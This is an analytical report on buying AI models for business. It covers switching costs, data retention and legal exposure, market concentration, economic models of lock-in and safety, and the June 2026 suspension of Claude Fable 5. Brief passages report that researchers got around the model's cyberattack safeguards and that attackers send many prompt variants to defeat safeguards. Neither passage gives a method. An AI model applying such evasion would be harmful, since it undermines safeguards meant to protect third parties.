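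Volume discounts give customers a reason to send all their work to the main supplier and keep the second one idle. But a supplier that receives no regular work may not have capacity when the customer needs it, as Windsurf found when it looked for other companies that could run Claude. Customers who send the second supplier a small share of everyday requests give up a little of the discount but learn whether the arrangement works.

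The table also leaves out any discount that the main supplier may give a customer who could credibly leave. The first company is $105,000 a year short of justifying its standby. A 3% discount would close that gap if the company spends $300,000 a month on AI, but it would need 29% if it spends $30,000 a month. Few suppliers would give such a small customer that much, and a customer that pays the published price may get no discount at all.

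## How concern over data shapes the choice of supplier

A new supplier also gets access to the customer's data. The insurer's accident reports contain names, injuries and medical details. Before sending them to another provider, the insurer has to ask whether that provider will train models on them, how long it will keep them and who can read them. The insurer also needs to know which courts could demand the reports and what it can take with it if it leaves. The answers can rule out a supplier that is cheaper and does better work.

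### What the providers promise

Whether a supplier trains its models on customers' data is the easiest concern to settle, and it gives buyers little reason to prefer one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over the others. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on data from business customers' software unless the customer opts in. Anthropic and Google also require permission, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention* and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

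Suppliers differ more in how long they keep prompts and answers. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a limit of 30 days, with exceptions. At Google, the time depends partly on the contract, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

| Provider | Usual storage of prompts and answers | Longer storage |
|---|---|---|
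| OpenAI | Up to 30 days, to detect abuse | If the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| Anthropic | Up to 30 days | Up to two years if automated systems flag the content |
| Google Cloud, for most of Google's own models | Up to 24 hours, to speed up answers | Up to 90 days for suspicious prompts |

Google's 90-day logs cover only customers on its standard online terms. Customers with a separate contract, the Google Cloud Master Agreement, are exempt by default from both the logging and review by Google's staff. Microsoft staff examine prompts and answers for signs of abuse, though customers with their own Microsoft account team can apply to change this.

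Businesses with stricter needs can ask for zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and answers once it has replied. OpenAI and Anthropic grant it only to customers they approve, and OpenAI can exclude particular models if it gives the customer written notice. On Google's cloud, customers may themselves have to turn off 24-hour storage, change a default that saves conversations, and avoid basing answers on Google Search, which stores queries for up to three days. An employee who switches on a feature can therefore put the company's data back into storage even if the contract hasn't changed.

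In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its strongest models. Every business that wanted Claude Fable 5 had to accept having its data stored for 30 days, whichever cloud it used. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests, as when an attacker sends hundreds of versions of a prompt hoping one will work. A small group of approved reviewers could read conversations that automated systems had flagged.

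Many businesses refused to accept Anthropic's data retention requirement. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the affected models, as Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, would not expose its private test questions. On 19 August, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep zero retention for its most capable models. It also previewed a monitoring method in which automated systems look for misuse in data the customer stores and report only the type of activity to OpenAI.

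Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. It opened the system for public testing in November, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. During the transition, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention, though Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company may withdraw this option.

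Here buyers did change a provider's terms. Anthropic's August risk report had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if rivals didn't adopt it too. OpenAI's offer was probably not the only reason Anthropic changed the rule, because news of the change leaked just a day after the offer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes work with more than 100 customers and talks with every American bank classed as globally systemically important. Smaller customers gained less, because the June rule stayed in force for non-enterprise subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

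### Storage in a country and control by its courts

Customers can often choose where a provider stores their data. OpenAI offers ten regions and charges 10% more for its newer models when a customer chooses one. But it promises to run models inside the chosen region only if that region is the United States, Europe or the United Arab Emirates. If a British insurer chooses the UK, OpenAI stores the insurer's accident reports there but may process them elsewhere.

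Even data that never leaves a country may be within reach of a foreign government. ActuIA explains that the CLOUD Act, an American law of March 2018, lets American authorities demand data from companies under American jurisdiction, wherever they store it. The authorities still need a warrant or another legal order, but the order applies to the company, so storing the data in Paris doesn't put it out of reach.

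On 10 June 2025, a French Senate committee investigating public purchasing asked Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, about data from UGAP, which buys for schools and town halls, according to Heise's *Not sovereign*. PPC Land reported that Carniaux could not guarantee under oath that such data would never go to the American authorities without French consent. Microsoft also said that no European company had been affected. The testimony therefore confirms that the American authorities have a legal power to obtain such data, but doesn't show that they often use it against European customers.

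To avoid this risk, the insurer needs a supplier outside American jurisdiction or a system in which the American company never holds readable data. A French supplier could still be ordered by French courts to hand over data, though a French town hall may find that acceptable.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT records

A court can also override a provider's promise to delete data. In the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company on 13 May 2025 to keep records it would otherwise have deleted. Willison noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered temporary chats and answers sent to paying customers' software. OpenAI had previously kept those answers for 30 days.

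According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, along with businesses whose software used OpenAI's models without a zero-retention agreement. It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, and it didn't affect customers with zero retention because OpenAI had never stored their data. OpenAI put the saved records in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

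OpenAI and the news publishers agreed to end the general duty to save records as of 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) left some duties in place. OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved, except records of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving records from accounts linked to websites the publishers had listed, wherever the requests came from.

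The lawsuit kept businesses' data in storage even though most of those businesses had nothing to do with their supplier's dispute. OpenAI's terms allow this because they make an exception for legal requirements. For a buyer comparing providers, "deleted after 30 days" is therefore a weaker promise than "never stored".

### What each safeguard leaves exposed

Zero retention is only one of the technical safeguards a buyer can choose, and each has gaps.

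| Safeguard | What it protects against | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero retention | Later theft of, or legal demands for, stored prompts and answers | Data during processing and anything an extra feature stores |
| Customer-held encryption keys | Theft of stored files and reading by the provider's staff | Data that the provider's software unlocks in order to use it |
| Confidential computing | Reading by the machine's operator during processing | Flaws in the chip or software and data the application sends elsewhere |
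| Self-hosted open-weight model | Access by the model's developer | Weaknesses in the customer's own security and legal demands on the customer |

The name "zero retention" is slightly misleading. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety checks even when it discards the conversation, and it may store content to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child abuse, because American law requires it to report them.

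With customer-held keys, the provider stores data encrypted and the customer can withdraw the key. But Google doesn't use that key for its abuse-detection logs or for the part of its 24-hour storage that it writes to disk. The data also has to be decrypted whenever software analyses it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that under both companies' new monitoring systems, employees may be unable to see a conversation, but the companies' software still has to read it. It adds that neither company had said whether a court could order access to logs on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI provider.

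Under Anthropic's system, alerts go to the customer and contain no prompts or answers. This keeps Anthropic's staff out of the customer's data, but as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, the customer has to find people to investigate the alerts. Unlike a bank, a small insurer may not already have a team to do this.

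Confidential computing protects data while a model is using it. The processor keeps the data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area that the machine's operator can't inspect. Before sending a report, the insurer's software can check that the approved program is running there. The insurer must still trust the chip maker and the program, which could save a copy of the report.

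A self-hosted model removes the model provider from the arrangement. But if the insurer rents the machines, the cloud provider may still be subject to the CLOUD Act. The insurer also has to check the software that comes with the model. Microsoft scans the software packaged with models it sells directly for weaknesses that could leak data, but it does not do this for every model in its catalogue. For most sensitive work, a checked open-weight model on the insurer's own machines probably offers the strongest protection, if the model is good enough and the insurer can secure it.

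### Whether data concerns concentrate purchases

Caution about data can lead a buyer to use fewer suppliers. Suppose the insurer spends $200,000 a year on a model and a rival would do the work for 10% less, saving $20,000 a year. If the legal and security review of a new data holder costs $50,000, the insurer needs two and a half years to recover that cost. If its present cloud offers the rival model and a $5,000 check is enough, it needs only three months. The insurer will therefore tend to add models but stay with one cloud.

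Large customers told Anthropic that the review is a burden because, for each new "trusted data vendor", they have to notify their own customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. The German engineer similarly found OpenAI's models easier to get approved when Microsoft runs them. Neither account is a record of purchases, and Anthropic was promoting its own solution, so they explain why buyers might concentrate their spending but don't show how many do.

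Buying through an existing cloud avoids a new review only if the data stays there. Data stayed within AWS for every Claude model on Amazon Bedrock before Fable 5, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). For Fable 5, customers had to let AWS send prompts and answers to Anthropic. Securosis, a security research firm, argued that once data left AWS, Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service with fewer features.

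Anthropic now says that customers' data stays with AWS or Google when they run the model. But Google's terms still require Fable 5 customers to share data with Anthropic, so a buyer should get a written answer before relying on either.

Rules for particular industries narrow the choice further. An American hospital that wants Anthropic to handle patient records under HIPAA, the health privacy law, can buy Claude directly or through Microsoft Foundry. It can't use the Claude Platform on AWS for this, even if it already buys everything else from AWS. Bedrock has its own rules, which the hospital would have to check with AWS.

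The new monitoring systems may also favour a customer's existing cloud. Anthropic doesn't charge for its system, but the cloud provider charges for storing and reading the logs and for moving them out. A customer with logs on AWS can avoid some of these charges by running the model there too.

Data concerns can also lead customers to spread their purchases across several models or suppliers. Orange, for example, can use Chinese models without sending their developers any data. A company that objected to Anthropic's June rule could have kept an older Claude model for sensitive files and used Fable 5 for the rest, or bought a rival's model. But dividing work this way doesn't give the company a second supplier for its sensitive files.

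An insurer can arrange a backup supplier with little extra exposure of its data by approving the supplier in advance, testing it on invented accident reports and sending it medical details only if the first supplier fails.

### How stored data makes leaving harder

Marciniak notes that data adapted to one supplier adds to the cost of switching. AI services create new kinds of such data. OpenAI can store a customer's conversations and searchable document collections until the customer deletes them, and Anthropic does the same with transcripts from the agents it hosts. This saves the customer from building its own storage, but after two years its agent may depend on thousands of past claims stored with one provider.

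Downloading the text solves only part of the problem. An agent's memory may consist of notes that one model wrote for its own use and that another may misread. A searchable collection usually contains lists of numbers that a particular model calculated from each document. Another provider's model can't use those numbers, so the insurer has to keep the original documents and process them again. A customer may have the sole right to use a fine-tuned model but no right to a copy of it.

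The insurer can avoid some of this by choosing features carefully. Anthropic's memory tool keeps an agent's notes in storage that the customer runs, and customers who host Anthropic's agents themselves also store the transcripts. Both arrangements make it easier to give a second model the same history.

Stored output can also disappear with a service. Before OpenAI closed its video service on 24 September 2026, customers had 48 hours to download each video they made. OpenAI doesn't promise that they can still download them. A business that needs such files has to copy them as it makes them.

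### Contract terms for leaving

Before it signs, the insurer could propose terms like these, in which "you" is the supplier:

- Export: "During the contract and for 90 days afterwards, we may download our conversations, agent memories, files and settings free of charge. You will provide them in a documented format that other companies' software can read."
- Fine-tuning: "You will give us the examples, settings and test results for any model you train for us. If it is based on an open-weight model, you will also give us the trained weights."
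- Deletion: "You will delete our data, including backups, within 30 days of our request and confirm this in writing. If a law or court prevents you, you will tell us what you are keeping and why, unless you are forbidden to."
- Changes to data terms: "You will give us 90 days' notice before you store our data for longer or let anyone else read it. If we object, we may leave without penalty."
- Model retirement: "You will give us 12 months' notice before you withdraw a model we use, and offer its replacement alongside it for at least the last three."
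- Help with exit: "For six months after we give notice, you will keep the service running at the same price and answer our new supplier's technical questions. Any minimum spend ends with the service."

The retirement term is set at 12 months because Kim found that far fewer developers moved late when OpenAI gave a year's warning. A provider may resist, because running old models takes up computers it could use for new ones. The deletion term could not have stopped the 2025 preservation order, but under it the insurer would have learned which of its records OpenAI was keeping. The insurer should also test the export term once a year by loading the files into its second supplier's system, since even a complete download may lack something the other model needs.

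Large buyers can negotiate such terms more easily than small ones, although some customers have a legal right to move their data regardless of the contract. A small firm on standard terms can still keep its own copies of prompts, conversations and training examples without needing the provider's consent.

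## Whether buyers spread their spending and providers respond

If customers' freedom to leave restrains providers, many buyers should have a real alternative to their main supplier, and providers should offer better prices or terms because of it. Low switching alone would not refute the argument, since the threat of leaving can work even when customers stay. But a provider has less reason to take that threat seriously if it is winning a growing share of its customers' spending.

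### Where the 81% figure comes from

A popular statistic suggests that buyers are adding suppliers quickly. In *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Messer (2026) charts a rise from 68% to 81% in the share of businesses using three or more model families, such as Claude or Gemini. The figures come from a survey of 100 senior executives by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), reported by Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*. All the executives worked for companies with revenue of at least $500 million.

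The survey counts model families "in testing or production", so it includes models that companies were only testing. More than 63% of the companies were testing Anthropic's models or had them in production, but only 44% had them in production. The polling company also chose the executives from its own database instead of at random, and all their companies were already using AI. If the earlier survey was about the same size, sampling error alone means the true increase could be anywhere between 1 and 25 percentage points.

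Using three model families doesn't necessarily give a company a second source either. a16z's survey the previous year found that companies bought from several developers mainly because each model was better at different tasks, and less because they feared lock-in. Wang and colleagues found the same division by task a year later, with OpenAI ahead in chatbots and customer support and Anthropic in software development. Many of the 81% may therefore be like the insurer that has three suppliers but has tested only one for each task.

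### Counting suppliers and counting money

Payment records are more reliable than executives' answers, and they also show buyers adding suppliers. Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, can see which AI companies its American customers pay. *Anthropic's breakout month*, by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian, reports that 16% paid both OpenAI and Anthropic around the start of 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that by October, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% paid both.

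Kharazian suggested that the overlap might exist because different teams prefer different models, or because companies are trying out a second supplier before settling on one. If most companies were only trying one out, the overlap should eventually shrink, but so far it has kept growing. Okta, whose software manages employees' logins, likewise found that most of its enterprise customers used more than one AI platform in June 2026. Okta doesn't count models that companies reach through gateways or clouds, so the true share is probably higher.

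However, companies don't rely equally on everything they pay for. Marshall reports that in VentureBeat's August survey, 69% of the 75 companies that had OpenAI's tools for building agents made them their main platform, compared with 38% of the 45 that had Anthropic's.

A count of businesses also gives the same weight to a small shop with two chatbot subscriptions as to a software company that spends millions. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. The typical firm in that top 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 for the typical firm overall. The big spenders are mostly technology, finance and technical service companies backed by venture capital. They have the money to test a second supplier, and providers have a strong reason to keep their business. Other customers benefit only if providers also improve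 their published prices and terms.

Businesses have been adding suppliers, but spending has become more concentrated. Venture capital firm Menlo Ventures' annual report on business AI, *2026* (2026), estimates what businesses pay to use models through APIs, the interfaces that let one program use another.

| Provider | Share of spending, 2025 | Share of spending, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
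| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| All others | 12% | 5% |

The two largest providers' combined share rose from 67% to 86%. Google's share fell, but its customers didn't necessarily leave. Total business spending on using AI grew more than fivefold, so if API spending grew as fast, Google's sales more than doubled. The leaders won most of the new work, and existing work may have stayed with the same providers. In an earlier Menlo Ventures survey from mid-2025, reported by BigDATAwire, only 11% of teams had changed providers in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider.

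The investors behind these surveys have a stake in the results. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic and puts it first with 55% of spending. a16z has invested in OpenAI and put it first in January with about 56% of large companies' spending. The surveys also cover different customers, since a16z left out AI coding start-ups, which use Claude heavily. Neither figure is precise, but one provider receives more than half of the spending in both surveys.

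Open-weight models are more important than their revenue suggests. Menlo Ventures found that they handled 19% of American companies' use, up from 11%, but received only 4% of the spending, down from 6%. The Chinese journalist 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, writes that the report drew on a September survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers. He also gives average prices for tokens, the short pieces of text in which providers measure use. A million tokens cost about $0.13 from an open model and $0.70 from a closed one. At those prices, 19% of use would account for about 4% of spending. Companies are therefore moving real work to open models, and spending figures barely reflect this. Most of this alternative comes from China, whose developers' models received 89% of the spending on open models.

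### The concentration index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. If four firms hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the largest firm then buys the smallest, the index rises to 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

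Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, applies the index to companies that sell access to language models:

| Period | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| Early 2024 | 3,215 | 3.1 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 2,650 | 3.8 |
| Early 2025 | 2,290 | 4.4 |
| Early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |

OpenAI's market share fell from 65% in 2023 to 34% in 2026, which accounts for the whole drop in the Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index. Its contribution to the index fell from 4,225 points to 1,156. DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% of the market within 18 months. The four largest companies together still held 81% in early 2026, down from about 95%.

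These market shares are estimates that Du inferred from indirect evidence, because none of the sources shows how much each company sold. Du collected the prices of 318 models from OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, along with 62 older price records and a database of 3,237 models from Epoch AI.

With a score of 2,086, the market of early 2026 was still highly concentrated under the merger guidelines that the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued in 2023, which set the threshold at 1,800. In such a market, the authorities would presume that a merger adding more than 100 points was harmful. Du calls the market "moderately concentrated" by an outdated American standard, which set the threshold at 2,500, and concludes that antitrust action is less urgent because the market is correcting itself.

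Menlo Ventures' figures, by contrast, suggest that spending became more concentrated. Squaring the three leaders' shares and adding them gives about 2,770 for 2025 and 4,070 for 2026, and the smaller providers would add little. Both calculations can be roughly right, because Du tries to cover the whole market, including cheap Chinese models, while Menlo Ventures covers what businesses pay. Developers may be trying a wider range of models even as most business spending goes to two companies.

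Nor does the index show whether customers can move, since five equal providers would score 2,000 either way.

### Price cuts and falling costs

Providers have cut their prices. Du notes that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $60 per million input tokens in 2020, while Google's much better Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 in early 2025. According to Kharazian, the average price that Ramp's customers paid per token fell by 21% in October 2026. The next month, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 at a price 20% lower than its predecessor's.

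Even a monopolist cuts its price when its costs fall, though. Suppose a sole supplier could give away 100 units a day and loses one of those daily sales for every dollar it adds to the price. If each unit costs $20 to supply, the most profitable price is $60. If the cost drops to $10, the most profitable price becomes $55. Under full competition, the price would have fallen from $20 to $10. The monopolist's customers receive only half of the saving and still pay far more than the service costs to supply. A 20% cut like Anthropic's could therefore happen whether customers exert strong pressure or none.

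Du attributes practically all of the fall in cost to better software and model design, and none of it to cheaper chips. This estimate is a residual, meaning whatever the measured inputs leave unexplained. Du knows what providers charged but not what it cost them to run their models, so some of the fall attributed to technology may instead be profit that competition forced providers to give up.

The timing of price cuts is better evidence of competition. Du finds that prices began to fall faster in May 2024, when DeepSeek started selling a model at $0.14 per million input tokens. OpenAI released GPT-4o the same month at $5, down from $30 for GPT-4, but that was probably too soon to be a response. In July, however, OpenAI released a small model at $0.15, almost the same price as DeepSeek's. The statistical test is limited because it has only 16 price records from before the change.

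Competition seems to have lowered prices less for the best models than for others. Du estimates that prices halve every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.5 years for mid-priced ones, but finds no clear trend for the most expensive. This fits the theory that alternatives mainly hold down the price of routine work. However, Du sorts models by price, so a top model that becomes cheap drops out of the expensive group, which makes that group's trend look flatter than it is.

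A more recent case suggests the same pattern. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the best American ones. Taboga reports that running a standard set of tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3 and $5,631 with Claude Fable 5. American companies responded with rapid product releases. Kimi was less of a threat than its price suggested, because it was less than half as fast as Fable 5 and Moonshot had to temporarily stop accepting new subscribers when it ran short of computing capacity.

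Providers that compete on quality are still responding to rivals, and this may be the response large customers want. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that buyers can infer almost nothing about the cost of a finished task from the price of a token, because an agent works through many steps and sometimes fails. A model that costs twice as much per token is cheaper overall if it needs a third of the tokens. But price is beginning to matter more to buyers. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), the share of companies that named token prices as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure rose from 11% in August to 23% in September.

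Kharazian expects SpaceXAI to put more pressure on prices. In October, 6.3% of businesses on Ramp paid SpaceXAI, up 2.2 percentage points from September. Anthropic's price cut in November may have been a response to SpaceXAI or Kimi K3, or a result of lower operating costs. The reason can't be determined from the size of the cut.

### Rival models on the same clouds

Providers have also changed where customers can buy their models. Microsoft, an early investor in OpenAI, long had exclusive rights to much of OpenAI's business, but the two companies loosened those rights in stages. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI's API products stayed exclusive to that cloud until April 2026, when the companies loosened this restriction too and OpenAI's models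 came to AWS.

OpenAI needed more computing power than one cloud could supply, but the October agreement already let it rent computers elsewhere. The April revision gave it access to businesses that buy through AWS. Those businesses could already get Claude there without a new supplier contract, so exclusivity was probably costing OpenAI sales. The revision looks like a response to customers' freedom to choose a rival.

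OpenAI's need for money and computers still played a part. Taboga notes that Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. An investor that rents computers to a model provider can also ask for the right to sell the provider's models, even if no customers have threatened to leave. The loosening therefore had at least two plausible causes, and pressure from customers explains the timing of the April change better than it explains Amazon's interest in the deal.

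Customers' influence is easier to see in cloud providers' decisions about which models to sell. Microsoft sells Anthropic's Claude although it has a stake in OpenAI, a competitor, and Google sells Claude alongside its own competing Gemini models. Both earn money from each sale, and Google's parent has also invested in Anthropic. But a provider that refused to offer a popular model would give its customers a reason to try another cloud.

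For the same reason, this wider choice can strengthen the clouds. A company that finds three model families on AWS has less need to open an account with Microsoft. But large companies' growing comfort with models hosted by the developer itself weakens the clouds' hold. Wang and colleagues found that about 80% of large companies were comfortable using such models, up from about 40% in March 2024.

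The clearest example of a provider responding to customers in 2026 was a change in contract terms. Anthropic withdrew its 30-day data retention rule for large businesses after many of them objected and OpenAI promised not to impose such a rule. Neither cheaper computing nor a need for more computing capacity can explain that decision.

### Whether the freedom to leave makes models safer

Customers who can demand lower prices might also demand safer models. Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine this idea and reach different results.

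*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies a vendor that sells an AI system to a business. The vendor decides how open it will be to audits and how much effort to put into preventing harm. The business buys the system if it meets a minimum standard for audits, and then decides how closely to monitor it. If the system causes harm, a regulator can punish the vendor, but only with evidence, which is more likely if the vendor is open and the business monitors closely.

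Monitoring is worthwhile for the business only if it can do something with what it finds, such as obtain compensation or credibly threaten to leave. Burnat and Davidson assume that lock-in weakens this recourse:

effective recourse = δ / (1 + s)

Here δ is the share of its losses that the business could recover if switching were free, and s is the switching cost. If δ is 1, a business with a switching cost of 1 can recover half of its losses, while one with a switching cost of 9 can recover only a tenth. The locked-in business therefore monitors less, so the vendor is less likely to be punished and does less to prevent harm. The vendor still meets the minimum audit standard, so its paperwork looks as good as before. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance.

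In their numerical example, the system would cause harm with a probability of 60% if the vendor did nothing to prevent it.

| Situation | Monitoring effort | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| High switching cost (s = 9) | 0.03 | 37% |
| Low switching cost (s = 1) | 0.10 | 27% |
| No switching cost (s = 0) | 0.15 | 21% |
| Low switching cost and strong independent audits | 0 | 0% |

Burnat and Davidson don't give the third row, but it follows from their equations. Even a business that can switch vendors for free faces about a third of the original risk, because it can't detect every problem and monitoring costs money. Independent audits have a stronger effect because their evidence doesn't depend on the vendor or the customer. In this example, strong enough audits eliminate the harm no matter how locked in the customer is.

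The numbers are invented, and the model has only one vendor, so the business never moves to a competitor. The link between lock-in and recourse is also an assumption, since a customer with a good contract might get compensation even if it could not leave. The model gives a plausible reason why easier switching could improve safety, but nobody has yet tested it on real vendors.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) looks at a model provider that sells to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency suffers the damage to its reputation. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety training and then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add their own training before they compete for customers.

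The provider has a reason to invest in safety even if nobody holds it responsible for accidents, because the agencies will pay more for a safer model. But it shares the benefit with them, so it may invest too little. The agencies compete with one another on safety and generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit.

Tsoy then considers what happens if the agencies can turn to another provider. Suppose an agency gains 100 from using the model, and the provider's bargaining power lets it take half of that, or 50. If a rival offers the agency an alternative worth 40, only 60 is left to negotiate over, so the fee falls to 30. Now suppose safety training would make the provider's model worth 10 more to the agency. The provider would receive half of this, or 5, with or without the rival. Either way, it would pay for the training if it cost 4 but not if it cost 6, even though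 the training is worth 10.

Competition among providers lowers fees in Tsoy's model but leaves their investment in safety unchanged. This result requires some switching costs, because without them providers would undercut each other until none made a profit. A customer that moves to an open-weight model may end up with less safety training in total, since it must do all the additional work itself.

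The two papers reach different conclusions partly because they describe different obstacles. In Burnat and Davidson's paper, customers have trouble proving what went wrong and obtaining a remedy, so being able to leave gives them a reason to investigate. In Tsoy's, customers know how safe the model is and already pay for that safety in the fee, so a rival changes only how the customer and provider divide the gains. Real customers can seldom measure a model's safety that well, so Tsoy's assumption is less realistic than Burnat and Davidson's for most buyers. But Burnat and Davidson's result depends on a regulator that can punish vendors, so it doesn't support leaving safety to the market.

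In both models, customers lack a strong reason to leave a provider over harm to somebody else. If criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital, the provider's other customers may lose nothing. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce.

Customers can even push a provider to relax a safety measure that burdens them. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule exposed customers' data, while much of the benefit would have gone to potential victims of the attacks it helped detect. Under the rule's replacement, Anthropic still monitors for misuse, but in a form customers would accept.

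## What happened when access was cut off

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic's customers, including those who bought through another company's cloud, lost access to its newest model in a single evening because of a government order. A technical fault can end access just as suddenly, whereas customers usually have some time to respond to a higher price or a new contract term. How well a customer copes with a sudden loss depends largely on whether its back-up fails for the same reason.

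### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It also released Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few organisations working on cyberdefence. Customers could get Fable 5 from Anthropic, from the large cloud providers or in products such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

On Thursday night, Amazon told the US government that its researchers had found a way around some of the model's safeguards against cyberattacks. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. On Friday the government spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, officials then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat.

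The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an export control, a rule that restricts foreigners' access to sensitive technology. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, even those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

American users lost the models too, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality immediately. Checking its own customers would not have been enough, because the companies hosting or reselling the model, and their customers, would also have had to keep foreigners out, according to *Total Recall*, by the research firm Forrester. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, adds that a company might breach such an order if a foreign employee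 accessed the model through an internal tool.

Buying through another cloud did not help. AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to the notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) gives the time as 01:26 UTC, or 9:26 p.m. in Washington, about four hours after the order reached Anthropic. AWS runs Claude on its own machines in Bedrock, but that did not protect its customers. Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry also lost the model, and GitHub (2026) suspended it throughout Copilot.

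Amazon was an investor in Anthropic, a seller of its model and the source of the report that led to the model's withdrawal. It told Axios that governments often ask large cloud providers about security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. Amazon may well have been right to report a suspected danger, but a buyer that chose Bedrock to depend less on Anthropic may not have expected its cloud provider to make a report that led to the model's withdrawal.

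All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that the order was unjustified because its tests showed that weaker models, including some from competitors, could do what Amazon's researchers had demonstrated. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, also thought the response was disproportionate. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had not taken the matter seriously enough. Customers had no say in the dispute.

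On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The cloud providers were to restore it as soon as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) shows that at least one Bedrock customer had the model back on 1 July.

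The export controls lasted 18 days, and customers were without Fable 5 for 19 days. Some news aggregators wrongly say Fable 5 returned on 18 June. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Remain Suspended Under US Export-Control Directive* (2026) corrects the site's earlier report that the model had returned that day with nationality checks. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were both still offline on 22 June.

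The restored service also behaved differently because Anthropic had added a filter. The filter blocks the technique Amazon had reported more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. A software company that had tested Fable 5 in its first three days would have had to test it again.

### What customers and banks did next

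The damage was probably small. Forrester thinks most businesses had not yet built the model into their products in any meaningful way, because it was only three days old. Many could return to what they had used the week before.

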